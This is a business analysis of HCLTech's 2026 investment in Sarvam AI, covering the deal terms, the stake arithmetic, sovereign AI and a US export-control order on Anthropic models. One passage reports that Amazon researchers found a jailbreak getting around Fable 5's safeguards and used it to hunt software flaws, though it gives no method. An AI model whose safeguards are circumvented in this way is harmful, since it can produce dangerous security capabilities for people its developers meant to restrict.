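# Why HCLTech led Sarvam AI's $300 million funding round

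## The June 2026 deal and the two companies

HCLTech is an Indian IT services company that builds, connects and runs computer systems for other organisations, mostly with products made by others. Sarvam AI is a young company in Bengaluru that trains its own AI models and specialises in Indian languages. On 15 June 2026 the two companies announced that HCLTech would invest $150 million in Sarvam, leading a funding round meant to reach $300 million.

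During the talks, Outlook Business, in *Sarvam AI To Raise $250Mn from Nvidia, Accel & HCLTech*, called the proposed deal one of the first recent cases of a major Indian IT company becoming a strategic investor in an AI start-up. A strategic investor buys a stake for business advantage as well as financial return. The business advantage probably explains most of HCLTech's decision. Its yearly revenue is nearly a hundred times what it paid for the stake, so even a good return on the shares would not change the company much.

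### HCLTech

HCLTech, legally HCL Technologies, is based in Noida, on the edge of Delhi. HCLTech (2026) reported revenue of $14.7 billion for FY26, the Indian financial year that ended on 31 March 2026. Revenue grew 3.9% in constant currency, which excludes the effect of exchange rates. The company had 227,181 employees at the end of the year, according to CIO&Leader's *HCLTech crossed US $14.6B in revenue*. Revenue per employee was about $65,000, roughly what one would expect of a business that mostly sells people's working time.

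HCLTech gets 73.8% of its revenue from IT and business services, which include running clients' networks and data centres, writing and maintaining their software, and handling some of their office work. This business grew by 3.7% in FY26. Engineering and R&D services, in which HCLTech's engineers help clients design their own products, grew by 9.8%. HCLTech also has some experience of selling its own technology through its software arm, HCLSoftware, whose revenue fell by 4.1% that year.

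HCLTech's customers are large organisations, and most of those it names are abroad. *Corporate Announcements*, its list of press releases, includes contracts in 2025 and 2026 with Volvo Cars, the German energy company E.ON, the Norwegian oil company Equinor, the Dutch bank ASN, Western Union and the city council of Dunedin in New Zealand, but few with Indian clients. This makes a specialist in Indian languages a less obvious investment than it might seem. But HCLTech wants more business in India. In January 2026 it called the country a strategic growth market and promoted a long-serving executive, Sandeep Saxena, to strengthen its leadership there. HCLTech reported growth of 5.7% in India in FY26, compared with 4.5% in Europe, 2.3% in the United States and 17.8% in the rest of the world.

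HCLTech already had AI models to offer these clients. It had announced a collaboration with OpenAI in June 2025, and in April 2026 it set up a business unit around Google's Gemini Enterprise. OpenAI and Google both make frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time, so HCLTech must have wanted something from Sarvam other than basic access to AI.

### Sarvam

Sarvam, from the Sanskrit for "everything", is the trading name of Axonwise Private Limited, which was incorporated on 14 July 2023. The legal name and incorporation date appear in HCLTech's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of the SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosures Requirements)* (2026), the notice HCLTech had to send to the Indian stock exchanges when it invested.

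Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam AI. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor In $75 Million Series B*, notes that both had worked on India's digital public infrastructure, the shared national systems for services such as identity and payments. Indian Startup News reported in *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4000 Nvidia GPUs* that both had also belonged to AI4Bharat, a research group for Indian-language AI. Kumar, the chief executive, also holds an adjunct post at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras.

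They set out to build a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model gives useful output. Sarvam 105B has 105 billion parameters and Sarvam 30B has 30 billion. Sarvam trained both models from scratch in India, although a start-up can sell an AI product without doing so by building on another company's model, which is far cheaper.

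Two more terms help explain what HCLTech might do with such models. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, publishes its parameters, so anyone the licence allows can download the model and run it on their own machines. With a closed model, the customer normally sends its data to computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and pays by use. A small language model needs little enough computing power to run on modest hardware, and companies often train it further on their own documents or for a single task. Sarvam says the 30B model can run on consumer hardware. A bank that wants to keep its records in its own building will often look for a model that is both small and open-weight.

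Few customers buy a model on its own, and Sarvam sells several products around its models. It has a platform for voice and text conversations, another for agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps), a system that reads handwriting and scanned records in Indian languages, and a service that lets outside developers call its models. In *Announcing Series B* (2026), Sarvam reported more than 2 million conversations and 10 million developer calls a day, and half a million hours of transcribed audio a month. It also said that its voice agents had gathered information from 17 million farmers for the agriculture ministry, and that an insurer had used them in a campaign to get 45 million policyholders to renew. HCLTech's filing names SBI Life, LIC, IDFC, Tata Capital and CRED as partners, all in Indian finance or insurance.

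Sarvam's revenue was much smaller than these usage counts might suggest. According to the filing, it had no revenue in FY24, ₹1.50 crore (₹15 million) in FY25 and an unaudited ₹45.10 crore (about $4.8 million at the June 2026 exchange rate) in FY26. The FY26 figure was thirty times the previous year's, but only about what HCLTech takes in every three hours. Part of the growth may not yet appear in the accounts, because the usage counts date from June and the financial year ended in March. Some uses, such as conversations with farmers on behalf of a ministry, may also bring in little money.

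By March 2026 Sarvam had raised only $54 million, including $41 million in a December 2023 round led by Lightspeed, an American venture capital firm, according to Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* (2026). Its earlier valuation is uncertain. The newsletter AJuniorVC, in *Can $1.5B Sarvam be India's Intelligence Infrastructure?*, puts the company's value in the 2023 round at $110 million. Outlook Business reported that the valuation rose more than sevenfold within two years to $1.5 billion, which implies an earlier value of about $200 million. On either figure, the new investors paid at least seven times the earlier price, and whether Sarvam was worth it is disputed.

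The Indian government had also backed Sarvam. PIB, the government's press office, lists the company among 12 organisations chosen to develop Indian foundation models under the ₹10,370 crore IndiaAI Mission. The support for Sarvam, in money and computing time, amounts to ₹246.72 crore, more than five times the company's FY26 revenue.

### What "sovereign" means

Both companies call what Sarvam makes "sovereign AI". Loosely, the phrase covers any AI whose data, models or computers stay under the control of a particular country or organisation, though sellers differ on which of these they mean. Sarvam's own definition, which also appears in HCLTech's *Sarvam raises $234 million in first close of $300 million Series B* (2026), is AI in which the "value loops of data, models, and agents remain within a country or company". The words "or company" make this definition much broader. A German manufacturer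 with a private model on its own premises would qualify without any government involvement.

Often the only concern is where data is kept. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, for which HCLTech became a launch partner in March 2026, lets customers keep their data on computers inside the European Union. Amazon, an American company, still owns the computers, and the models that run on them can come from anywhere.

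A foreign supplier that controls a model can change it, raise its price or withdraw it, and a foreign government can order the supplier to do so. *Sarvam Leads Indic AI Funding with $345 Million in 2026, Tracxn Reveals* (Das, 2026) links some of the new interest in sovereign models to an American export-control order of 12 June 2026 against the models of Anthropic, a US developer. Foreign suppliers and governments don't have that kind of control over Sarvam 105B, because an Indian company trained it and holds the weights.

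In July 2026 HCLTech (2026) also announced a plan to spend up to ₹3,500 crore on its own AI data centres, more than twice what it had paid for its Sarvam shares. Clients could run any model there without renting computers from an American cloud company.

A product can be sovereign in one of these ways and dependent in another. Sarvam, for example, trained its models on American hardware, using Nvidia's H100 chips, networking equipment and much of its software, as NVIDIA's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* describes. India has a model of its own, but it would need the continued goodwill of Nvidia and the US government to train the next one in the same way.

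### The terms

Sarvam announced that it had raised $234 million in the first close of a $300 million Series B, usually a start-up's second large funding round. A first close means that some investors have signed while the company is still raising the rest. HCLTech supplied $150 million of the $234 million, nearly two thirds. The other $84 million came from Bessemer Venture Partners, a new investor, and two existing shareholders, Khosla Ventures and Peak XV Partners. Entrepreneur India's *NVIDIA Leads USD 74 Million Investment in Sarvam AI* (2026) also lists Lightspeed, but Sarvam's announcement does not.

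HCLTech paid ₹1,427.25 crore in cash for 41,421 equity shares and a 10.46% stake in Sarvam. The purchase needed no government or regulatory approval, and HCLTech completed it on 25 June.

Sarvam said it would spend the money on research towards its next frontier model for agents, coding and cybersecurity, and on computing power to serve more customers in its main industries. In the filing, HCLTech said it was investing mainly so that it could develop language models for particular industries and clients around the world, and sell sovereign AI to governments and regulated firms.

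HCLTech may not have planned to fund so much of the round. Outlook Business, in *India's Sarvam AI Eyes $350 Mn Round Backed by Nvidia, Amazon*, had earlier relayed a report that three strategic investors, Nvidia, Amazon and HCLTech, would together put in $150–200 million. Neither Nvidia nor Amazon was among the investors Sarvam announced in June. If the report was accurate, HCLTech alone put in what the three had planned to invest together, and it became the lead investor partly because the other two stayed out.

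### The size of the stake

HCLTech's $150 million bought 10.46% of Sarvam, although it is exactly 10% of the $1.5 billion valuation. Neither company's announcement explains the difference, but one can infer the reason from the published figures. The $1.5 billion is a post-money valuation, meaning it includes the new investment, and it seems to count the whole $300 million. In June, $66 million of that had yet to arrive. Without it, Sarvam was worth $1.434 billion, and $150 million is 10.46% of that. By the same reasoning, the investors valued Sarvam at $1.2 billion before the round, and HCLTech's share would fall to 10.0% once the remaining money arrived.

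In August, Sarvam raised the rest of the money and slightly more than it had asked for. It issued 20,251 new shares at ₹344,570 each, raising close to ₹698 crore, or about $74 million. Nvidia was the largest buyer, paying roughly $25 million for a 1.66% stake. Glade Brook Capital took 1.33%, and Gaja Capital, the investment firm Activate, and several individuals and family offices bought smaller stakes. The venture arm of IndiGo, an airline that already used Sarvam's technology, also bought a smaller stake, Times of Oman reported in *IndiGo Ventures backs sovereign AI firm Sarvam in Series B funding round* (2026).

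These figures are consistent with the inference. If HCLTech's 41,421 shares are 10.46% of the company, there are about 396,000 shares in total. The August issue raises the total to about 416,000 and reduces HCLTech's stake to 9.95%, the figure Kanchwala gives. At ₹344,570 a share, the company is worth ₹14,342 crore, which also matches the valuation she reports.

| | First close, June 2026 | Round at its $300 million target | After the August issue |
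|---|---|---|---|
| New money raised | $234 million | $300 million | about $308 million |
| Value of Sarvam | $1.434 billion (inferred) | $1.5 billion | about $1.51 billion |
| HCLTech's stake | 10.46% | 10.0% (inferred) | 9.95% |

Other sources give different totals. In June, Bar & Bench's *Trilegal, TT&A, Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas act on Sarvam AI* (2026), a notice about the law firms on the deal, reported that Sarvam was raising the full $300 million, which was still the target at the time. The data company Tracxn counts $345 million for 2026, which Das breaks down into rounds of $255 million and $90 million. Both rounds are larger than the sums in Sarvam's announcement and in reports of its August filing, and it is unclear why. The total of about $308 million is safer because it agrees with the share counts.

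HCLTech paid ₹1,427.25 crore for 41,421 shares, which also works out at ₹344,570 each, so Nvidia paid the same price per share in August as HCLTech had in June. But HCLTech's filing describes its shares as equity shares, while all but seven of the shares issued in August were preference shares, whose holders are usually paid first if the company fails or is bought. If HCLTech used the term "equity shares" strictly, it paid the same price for a weaker claim.

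The founders together kept 38.44% of Sarvam after August. That is nearly four times HCLTech's holding but well short of half, though Kanchwala calls it a majority interest. HCLTech's filing describes a "minority investment" and does not mention a seat on Sarvam's board or any exclusive right to its models.

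## HCLTech's case: private and sovereign AI as a new source of growth

HCLTech hopes to earn more from selling services around Sarvam's models than from its Sarvam shares. C. Vijayakumar, its chief executive, argues that large organisations will want private AI systems under their own control and will pay HCLTech to build and run them. HCLTech has good reason to look for new business, since AI is lowering the price of much of what it already sells.

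### Falling prices for routine work

IT services companies charge for some work by the hour. If AI lets an engineer fix a fault in half the time, the client pays for half as many hours. For other work, such as five years of application support, they charge a fixed price and can at first keep any savings from AI. But clients know that the work has become cheaper, and many large contracts commit the supplier to cut its charges every year. Vijayakumar told analysts in July that these cuts are why HCLTech's revenue tends to dip between April and June (*HCL Technologies Limited Q1 FY'27 Earnings Conference Call*, 2026). When a contract comes up for renewal, a rival can also use AI to offer a lower price.

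The industry calls this effect deflation. Vijayakumar estimated it in April, in the *HCL Technologies Limited Q4 & Annual FY'26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), and gave forecasts for the whole IT services market.

| Type of work | Share of the market in April 2026 | Forecast growth per year | Forecast share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-disrupted": application support, traditional infrastructure operations, customer support | 40% | −3% to −5% for a few years | 25% eventually |
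| "AI-amplified": data, cybersecurity, cloud | 55% | about 10% or more | slightly above 55% |
| "AI-native": AI data centres, AI engineering, chip design | 5% | 30% | over 20% in five years |

These forecasts are rough and aren't fully consistent. At the growth rates in the table, AI-native work would make up about 13% of the market after five years. It would need to grow more than 40% a year to reach 20%.

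Vijayakumar estimated deflation at 2–3% a year for HCLTech's own mix of services. He seems to have meant 2–3% of the whole company's revenue, or $290–440 million a year. If so, HCLTech is more exposed than the average firm, because when 40% of a market shrinks by 3–5%, the whole market shrinks by only 1.2–2%.

An analyst on the April call doubted that AI had changed much. He said clients had always negotiated cuts of 10–15% over the life of a renewed contract, which also comes to about 3–5% a year. Vijayakumar replied that his estimate covered only the additional effect of AI, and that very little of it had reached HCLTech's results. He expected it to show from FY27, though new contracts already reflected it. Work that would once have brought in $100 million might now bring in about $80 million, so HCLTech had to put in 25–30% more effort to book the same total. It had also turned down at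 least $1 billion of traditional work because the prices no longer made sense.

Another analyst asked whether deflation would speed up as models improved. Vijayakumar thought better models would mostly speed up software development, and people would still have to supervise AI in the other areas. He was judging by the models of April 2026. Developers have released stronger ones since, so 2–3% could well be too low.

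The Chatter, a newsletter from the Indian stockbroker Zerodha, found that the same productivity gains from AI appeared as discounts at some IT companies and as higher prices at others. The finance chief of Infosys, one of HCLTech's main rivals, described both on a single call. HCLTech's staff fell by 3,292 in the June quarter, while its revenue per employee was 3.3% higher than a year earlier.

HCLTech's forecast to investors for FY27 was correspondingly modest. In April it expected revenue to grow by 1–4% in constant currency, after 3.9% the year before. Deflation and spending cuts by a few large clients were among the reasons. In October it raised the bottom of the range to 2.5%. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *HCLTech Q2 profit rises 21% YoY, narrows FY27 revenue guidance*, also gives the new range for services alone, 3–4%. The earlier range for services was 1.5–4.5%, so HCLTech no longer expected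 either the slowest or the fastest growth in its April forecast.

### What HCLTech already earns from AI

HCLTech reports its "advanced AI" revenue every quarter. In October 2025, it announced that this revenue had passed $100 million (HCLTech, 2025). A year later, the figure had reached $219 million, up 78%, according to IANS's *HCLTech Q2 profit rises 21 pc to Rs 5,132 crore* (2026).

| Quarter ending | Advanced AI revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
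|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | about $123 million (inferred from the 78% growth) | |
| December 2025 | about $146 million (inferred from the next quarter's growth) | about 19% (inferred) |
| March 2026 | $155.1 million | 6.1% |
| June 2026 | $171 million | 10.6% |
| September 2026 | $219 million | 28.4% |

Advanced AI still makes up only about 6% of HCLTech's revenue, but it accounts for all of the company's recent growth. Its revenue grew by about $96 million between the September quarters of 2025 and 2026. HCLTech (2026) reported that total revenue rose by 2.2% in dollars over the same period, to $3.7 billion, an increase of only about $80 million. Revenue from everything else must therefore have fallen slightly. At an annual rate, the increase in advanced AI revenue is about $385 million, which is within the range that HCLTech expects to lose to deflation, so for now the new work seems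 roughly to replace the old.

It is harder to tell whether HCLTech's new AI work adds to its total revenue. Business Today's *AI revenue is surging at Indian IT firms* (2026) raises the possibility that AI is cannibalising traditional services. If a client replaced a support contract with an AI contract for the same job, HCLTech's AI revenue would rise but its total would not. The switch could still be worth making, because the client might otherwise take the job to a competitor. Comparison with other companies doesn't help much. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) reports annualised AI revenue of $3.1 billion against HCLTech's $876 million, but EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) warns that the companies define AI revenue differently.

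A more serious problem with using these figures to justify the Sarvam investment is that, although HCLTech can clearly sell AI services, this revenue is not evidence that its clients want to buy small private models. In April, Vijayakumar named five areas of new AI services: AI for robots and other physical equipment, the construction of AI data centres, the design of chips that run AI models, AI-led marketing, and HCLTech's own software platforms. Private language models were not among them. Two of the largest contracts he described, worth over $100 million and over $180 million, were for data centres for large technology companies.

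### The hybrid architecture

In July, Vijayakumar argued for private models, saying that sovereign AI is for companies as well as governments. He said a company's data and know-how give it its competitive edge, and companies "don't want the value disappearing into someone else's models". He therefore expects large organisations to use both small language models and frontier models. The small models, further trained on the organisation's own data, would run on its premises or in an isolated part of a cloud company's data centre. Frontier models would do some of the remaining work, accessed through a gateway, a program that controls what may leave the organisation's network. HCLTech calls this a hybrid or tiered design.

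Vijayakumar described the design only in general terms. Suppose that an Indian bank used it to process loan applications:

1. A shopkeeper applies for a loan and sends tax returns, bank statements and a handwritten account book in Marathi.
2. A small model on the bank's own computers reads the documents, lists the shopkeeper's income and debts, and compares them with the bank's lending rules. HCLTech has trained the model further on the bank's old loan files, so it makes fewer mistakes with the bank's forms and terms.
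3. For most applicants, the small model then drafts a summary and a loan officer makes the decision. No customer data leaves the bank.
4. This shopkeeper, however, also owns shares in several companies that lend to one another, and the small model can't establish who owes what. It passes the question to the gateway. The gateway checks that the bank allows such questions to go outside, replaces names and account numbers with codes, keeps a record, and chooses a frontier model at a reasonable price.
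5. The frontier model works out the debts and returns an answer. The gateway puts the names back, and the loan officer reads the answer with the rest of the file.

The fourth step is hard to reconcile with another of Vijayakumar's principles, that by default no data, prompt or context leaves the organisation. Even without names, an unusual group of companies in a small town may be easy to recognise. A bank that took the principle literally would keep every customer file inside and use frontier models only for work without customer data, such as writing software or explaining a new regulation. Relying on the gateway instead would give it better answers to hard questions, but with some risk.

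The private model lets the bank decide who can see the files and how long to keep them, and no foreign supplier can cut off the service. But it also brings risks, because the bank, or HCLTech on its behalf, has to protect the system against intruders and keep it up to date. With an outside model, the supplier does most of this work, and the bank depends on the supplier to honour its contract.

Suppliers of frontier models normally charge by the token, a short piece of text, so the bank's bill rises with every file. A private model costs a lot at the start, for training and hardware, but little for each additional file. In an invented example, a private system with a fixed cost of $20,000 a month that saves 10 cents on each file would become cheaper once the bank processed more than 200,000 files a month. A large bank with a routine task might reach that volume, but a small bank probably wouldn't.

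This argument weakens if frontier models become cheaper. If the saving per file dropped to 5 cents, the bank would need 400,000 files. In July, Vijayakumar acknowledged to an analyst that token costs might fall, but he expected organisations to use so many more tokens that their total bills would still rise. That would help private models if use grew faster than prices fell and small models could do the extra work. If the extra work is mostly difficult tasks, it will go to frontier models.

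HCLTech can make money from both private models and those of frontier developers. It already worked with OpenAI and Google, and in October 2026 it signed a partnership with Anthropic. The New Indian Express' *HCLTech partners with Anthropic to expand enterprise AI deployment with safety controls* (2026) reports that HCLTech will set up a separate business unit for the partnership. HCLTech therefore doesn't need to predict how much work clients will keep on private models. It would lose out only if clients could set up the whole system without much help.

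### How HCLTech could earn money with Sarvam

HCLTech could earn money from the partnership in at least six ways. In the table, "documented" means that HCLTech or Sarvam has publicly described the plan, not that a client has paid for anything.

| Source of income | What the client would pay for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Preparing data and adapting a small model to one company or industry | Documented |
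| Integration | Industry applications that use Sarvam's platforms and connect to the client's systems | Documented |
| Operation | Monitoring, support and updates | Documented |
| Software | HCLTech's own data products and other software | Documented in outline |
| Hosting | Computing power in HCLTech's planned data centres | Plausible |
| Resale | Access to Sarvam's models, with a margin for HCLTech | Plausible |

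Vijayakumar has emphasised training most. Every client's model needs a lot of work on data and sometimes research, and he thinks this could become "another engineering services wave". The work suits a company with more than 200,000 employees, because a model trained for one insurer won't simply work for the next, and HCLTech can charge again. HCLTech has started to train some of its staff to build small language models. There are also early signs of demand. Vijayakumar said in July that financial clients were spending more on data and analytics, much of it to prepare for their own AI systems. That preparation would be useful with any supplier's model, however, so it is weak evidence of demand for Sarvam's.

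The two companies have agreed on a rough division of labour for integration. Sarvam's founders said that Sarvam would keep building platforms and HCLTech would develop industry-specific applications on top of them, according to *Here's why HCLTech is betting $150 million on Sarvam* (Agarwal, 2026). For instance, an insurer might use Sarvam's speech model inside a claims system that HCLTech designed and connected to the insurer's records. This would be much the same work HCLTech does with other companies' software. Vijayakumar also described managed services as part of the joint offering, so HCLTech presumably expects to run some of these systems for a regular fee.

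Vijayakumar has promised to bring HCLTech's "data products and IPs" to the partnership but has not said which ones. HCLTech's software arm, HCLSoftware, was already in this market. In February 2026, four months before the Sarvam deal, Sify (2026), an Indian digital services provider, announced a managed sovereign AI service with HCLSoftware for Indian companies. Sify supplied the computers and foundation models. The service shows that HCLTech has a practical way to sell its software without Sarvam.

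Hosting is plausible because HCLTech wants to run small models for particular industries in its planned data centres, and Sarvam's would be an obvious choice for Indian clients. Resale is the weakest of the six because Sarvam already sells its models directly to developers and would receive most of the price of any resale.

There is little sign of joint business so far. In late November 2026, the headlines in HCLTech's *Newsroom* included the Anthropic partnership and a set of 20 AI products for different industries, but none mentioned a joint product or customer with Sarvam. HCLTech may have contracts or trials that it hasn't announced, and five months is a short time to sell a new system to a bank or a ministry. Vijayakumar described the market as early-stage. Sarvam can't have contributed much to the 16.9% growth in HCLTech's Indian revenue in the June quarter, because HCLTech completed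 the investment only five days before the quarter ended.

The business would have to become large before it made a difference to HCLTech. HCLTech's revenue was $14.8 billion in the twelve months to June 2026. One percent of that is $148 million, about 31 times what Sarvam earned in FY26, so the growth has to come from HCLTech's own work. At HCLTech's usual revenue per employee, $148 million is a year's work for about 2,300 people. If an average client paid $2 million a year for a private model and related work, HCLTech would need 74 clients to reach that amount.

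HCLTech could conceivably find 74 clients, since it runs technology for hundreds of large organisations. But this would probably take several years, and many of the clients would have to be outside India. When an analyst asked in July whether HCLTech could take Sarvam's cheap models to global clients, Vijayakumar said there was an opportunity and that the tiered design was attracting a lot of interest. He did not name a client or give a revenue target.

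### Whether the partnership needed a stake

HCLTech could have done all of this under an ordinary commercial contract, as it does with most of its technology partners. In November 2026 HCLTech (2026) announced a sovereign AI partnership with Cohere, a Canadian company that also develops language models. Cohere chose HCLTech as one of its preferred integrators in Canada and Germany, and the two plan to start with insurance, finance and manufacturing. One proposed use is checking insurance claims against rules that vary by location, which is close to what Sarvam and HCLTech might offer an Indian insurer. EconoTimes' *HCLTech and Cohere Plan Sovereign AI Projects in Canada and Germany* (2026) describes the partnership without mentioning any purchase of shares. It also notes that HCLTech had already referred to the signed partnership on its 12 October earnings call, less than four months after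 completing the Sarvam investment.

Part of Vijayakumar's answer on the July call was that the investment underscored HCLTech's commitment to building AI and showed that HCLTech was "an AI innovator, not just an adopter". This argument has some merit. Any company can announce a partnership at almost no cost, and many such announcements lead to nothing. An Indian ministry choosing a supplier may take HCLTech more seriously because it has put $150 million into an Indian developer. HCLTech could also afford the investment, which cost about four weeks of free cash flow.

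HCLTech can keep its stake in Sarvam without ever building a product with the company. The Free Press Journal quotes HCLTech's filing as calling the purchase an "independent investment". The money was for Sarvam's own plans, so HCLTech will have to spend more if it wants to build a joint product.

The other part of his answer, about expertise, is more convincing. Vijayakumar said that Sarvam's research capabilities would be useful as HCLTech built systems for training small models, and that a closer partnership would help it do the work better. Sarvam's engineers have trained large models from scratch, which few people in India have done. Downloading an open-weight model from elsewhere would not give HCLTech that expertise. As a large shareholder, HCLTech may find it easier to get the engineers' time, although a well-paid consulting contract might have secured that too.

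In the same answer, Vijayakumar said that HCLTech need not depend on Sarvam's models because "there are other options as well". This makes HCLTech's plan safer, because if Sarvam falls behind, HCLTech can put another small model in the bank's computers and still charge for the training, integration and support. HCLTech could also get most of the growth he hopes for without owning shares in Sarvam.

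## The case for owning part of a model supplier

The usual argument for buying the shares anyway is that an IT services company that only installs other people's AI will keep a shrinking part of the income. Sharma and Goel (2026), in *Why Sarvam's unicorn round is a test case for India's sovereign AI*, set out much of it two days after the companies announced the deal. With the points that others have added, it has four steps:

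1. Indian IT services companies grew by installing, adapting and maintaining software that foreign technology companies owned.
2. As AI models become the basis of business software, whoever controls the models will earn more, and the companies that install them will earn less.
3. A foreign company that controls a model can raise its price or sell directly to the installers' clients. Its government can also order it to cut off access.
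4. An IT services company should therefore own part of a model supplier, preferably one in its own country.

### Who makes the argument

Most of the people who make this kind of argument sell AI or invest in it. Sharma and Goel quote four of the people in the table below. Vivek Raghavan's view comes from his interview with Agarwal (2026), *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional*. Pratyush Kumar's comes from Inshorts' *Sarvam CEO calls for AI sovereignty after Anthropic curbs access*, and Aakrit Vaish's from The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

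| Person | View | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar | India can't rely on foreign companies for AI, and access to a model is not ownership | Founded Sarvam and own 38% of it |
| Aakrit Vaish | The American order of June 2026 "completely changes things" | Founded Activate, which bought Sarvam shares in August |
| Kunal Khanna | The stake secures intellectual property for HCLTech at the deepest layer of the technology | Sells an AI-powered networking platform, Match It Up |
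| Rishabh Sagar | HCLTech gains technology, talent and influence over Sarvam's products | Sells AI video-editing software, CRAON.AI |
| Vineet Moroney | Countries need to own the weights, data and infrastructure | Works for Xoriant, a digital engineering company |
| Sorabh Bajaj | India needs models built from scratch on Indian data | None obvious; he directs a centre at FLAME University in Pune |

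Bajaj was talking mainly about language and culture. He thinks Western models contain too little knowledge about India. That is a reason for the country to have its own models, but it gives an IT services company little reason to own one.

The critics have commercial interests too. Nandan Nilekani said in 2024 that India should become the "use-case capital of the world" and not build "one more LLM" (large language model), as Business Today (2026) recalled. He is the chairman of Infosys, which makes its money from use cases. Phil Fersht, whose company HFS Research sells research on the IT services industry, says in the company's *Anthropic pulling the plug will push Indian IT firms to adopt model-agnostic* (2026) that value is moving away from the model and towards data engineering, knowledge of the client's industry, and the work of connecting and governing several models. HCLTech already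 sells most of this, so if Fersht is right, it needs good engineers more than shares in Sarvam.

### Whether control of a model brings in the money

Investors expect the leading developers to earn a great deal. Anthropic's valuation in May 2026 was $965 billion (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), more than 600 times Sarvam's. A frontier developer can charge high prices because few others can do the same work. But small models are much easier to replace, and some developers give the weights away, so it is hard to charge far more for one than it costs to run.

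In one discouraging example, Krutrim, another prominent Indian developer, moved from building foundation models to selling cloud services, The Next Web reports. Sarvam is also looking beyond its own models, and evidently expects to make money from running foreign ones. On 17 November 2026 it opened Token Factory, a service that lets customers use both Sarvam's models and foreign ones on computers in India. The foreign models are presumably open-weight, since developers of closed models rarely let other companies run them. On the same day, though, Raghavan warned that India could become a "digital colony" that exports data and imports intelligence, much as it once exported cotton and imported cloth (Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026)).

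The history in the first step doesn't clearly support the conclusion either. Software makers may have earned better profits, but HCLTech and the other companies that installed their software still did well.

There is a real danger that a supplier will sell directly to clients, but Sarvam poses that danger too. In their June announcement, the two companies said the new money would help Sarvam expand its "forward-deployed" work, in which a supplier's engineers work closely with the client. Sarvam's main markets are banking, insurance, government technology and defence. The Next Web's *Sarvam becomes India’s newest AI unicorn with a $234m round* counts their almost exact match with HCLTech's markets as an advantage, but they are also where the two companies are most likely to compete. The founders say HCLTech will build the industry applications, but an insurer that already has Sarvam's engineers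 in its office may well ask them to build its applications instead.

### The American order of June 2026

Just before HCLTech and Sarvam announced their deal, supporters of the argument got a vivid example of a supplier cutting off access. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June (already Saturday in India), Anthropic received a US government export-control order to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national. The order applied both inside and outside the United States, and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

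The two models have the same underlying capabilities. Fable 5 has more safeguards and was for general use, while Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. Anthropic could not practically separate users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found one for Fable 5 and used it to look for security flaws in software. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

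The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that exports of "the Mythos or Fable models" no longer needed a licence (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Bove adds that Anthropic would let federal authorities test frontier models before release.

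India still didn't get Mythos 5, even though Lutnick's letter had removed the licence requirement for both models. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) attributes this to export restrictions that Washington had kept in place, but the obstacle was probably less formal. Anthropic said that it had clearance to release Mythos 5 to American organisations and would "coordinate with the government" on access for foreign partners (MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, said the ministry was instead testing critical code with other models, which he judged to be 60–70% as capable as Mythos 5.

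The immediate effect on Indian IT companies was small. TCS had the worst timing, having announced only the day before that it would train 50,000 employees on Claude. But analysts told Business Today that most such partnerships were at an early stage and that ongoing projects were unlikely to suffer. Most of the large companies also worked with more than one AI supplier. Iti Choudary of the research firm Everest Group, however, expected delays and contract reviews for projects that relied on the most advanced Claude models. Others pointed out that most business uses of AI don't need the latest model and that clients could still use Anthropic's older ones.

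The nationality rule may have worried HCLTech most. If Anthropic had been able to enforce it user by user, an American bank could have kept using Fable 5 while the Indian engineers who maintain the bank's systems could not, even in the bank's own office. Most of HCLTech's employees are Indian and many of its clients are American, so a longer order of this kind could have disrupted a lot of its work. A second American supplier would not have been a safe alternative, because OpenAI had also received a request to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

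### Why the order can't explain the deal

The dates show that HCLTech had settled on the investment well before the American order. The Next Web nevertheless mentioned the order among its reasons for writing that the timing of Sarvam's funding round was "not an accident".

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | HCLTech announces its partnership with OpenAI |
| 26 March 2026 | First reports that HCLTech is in talks to invest in Sarvam |
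| 14 May 2026 | Reports that HCLTech will lead the round with $150 million |
| 12 June 2026 | The US government orders Anthropic to suspend access |
| 15 June 2026 | HCLTech and Sarvam announce the deal |
| 25 June 2026 | HCLTech completes its purchase |
| 30 June 2026 | The US government lifts the order |
| 12 October 2026 | HCLTech announces its partnership with Anthropic |

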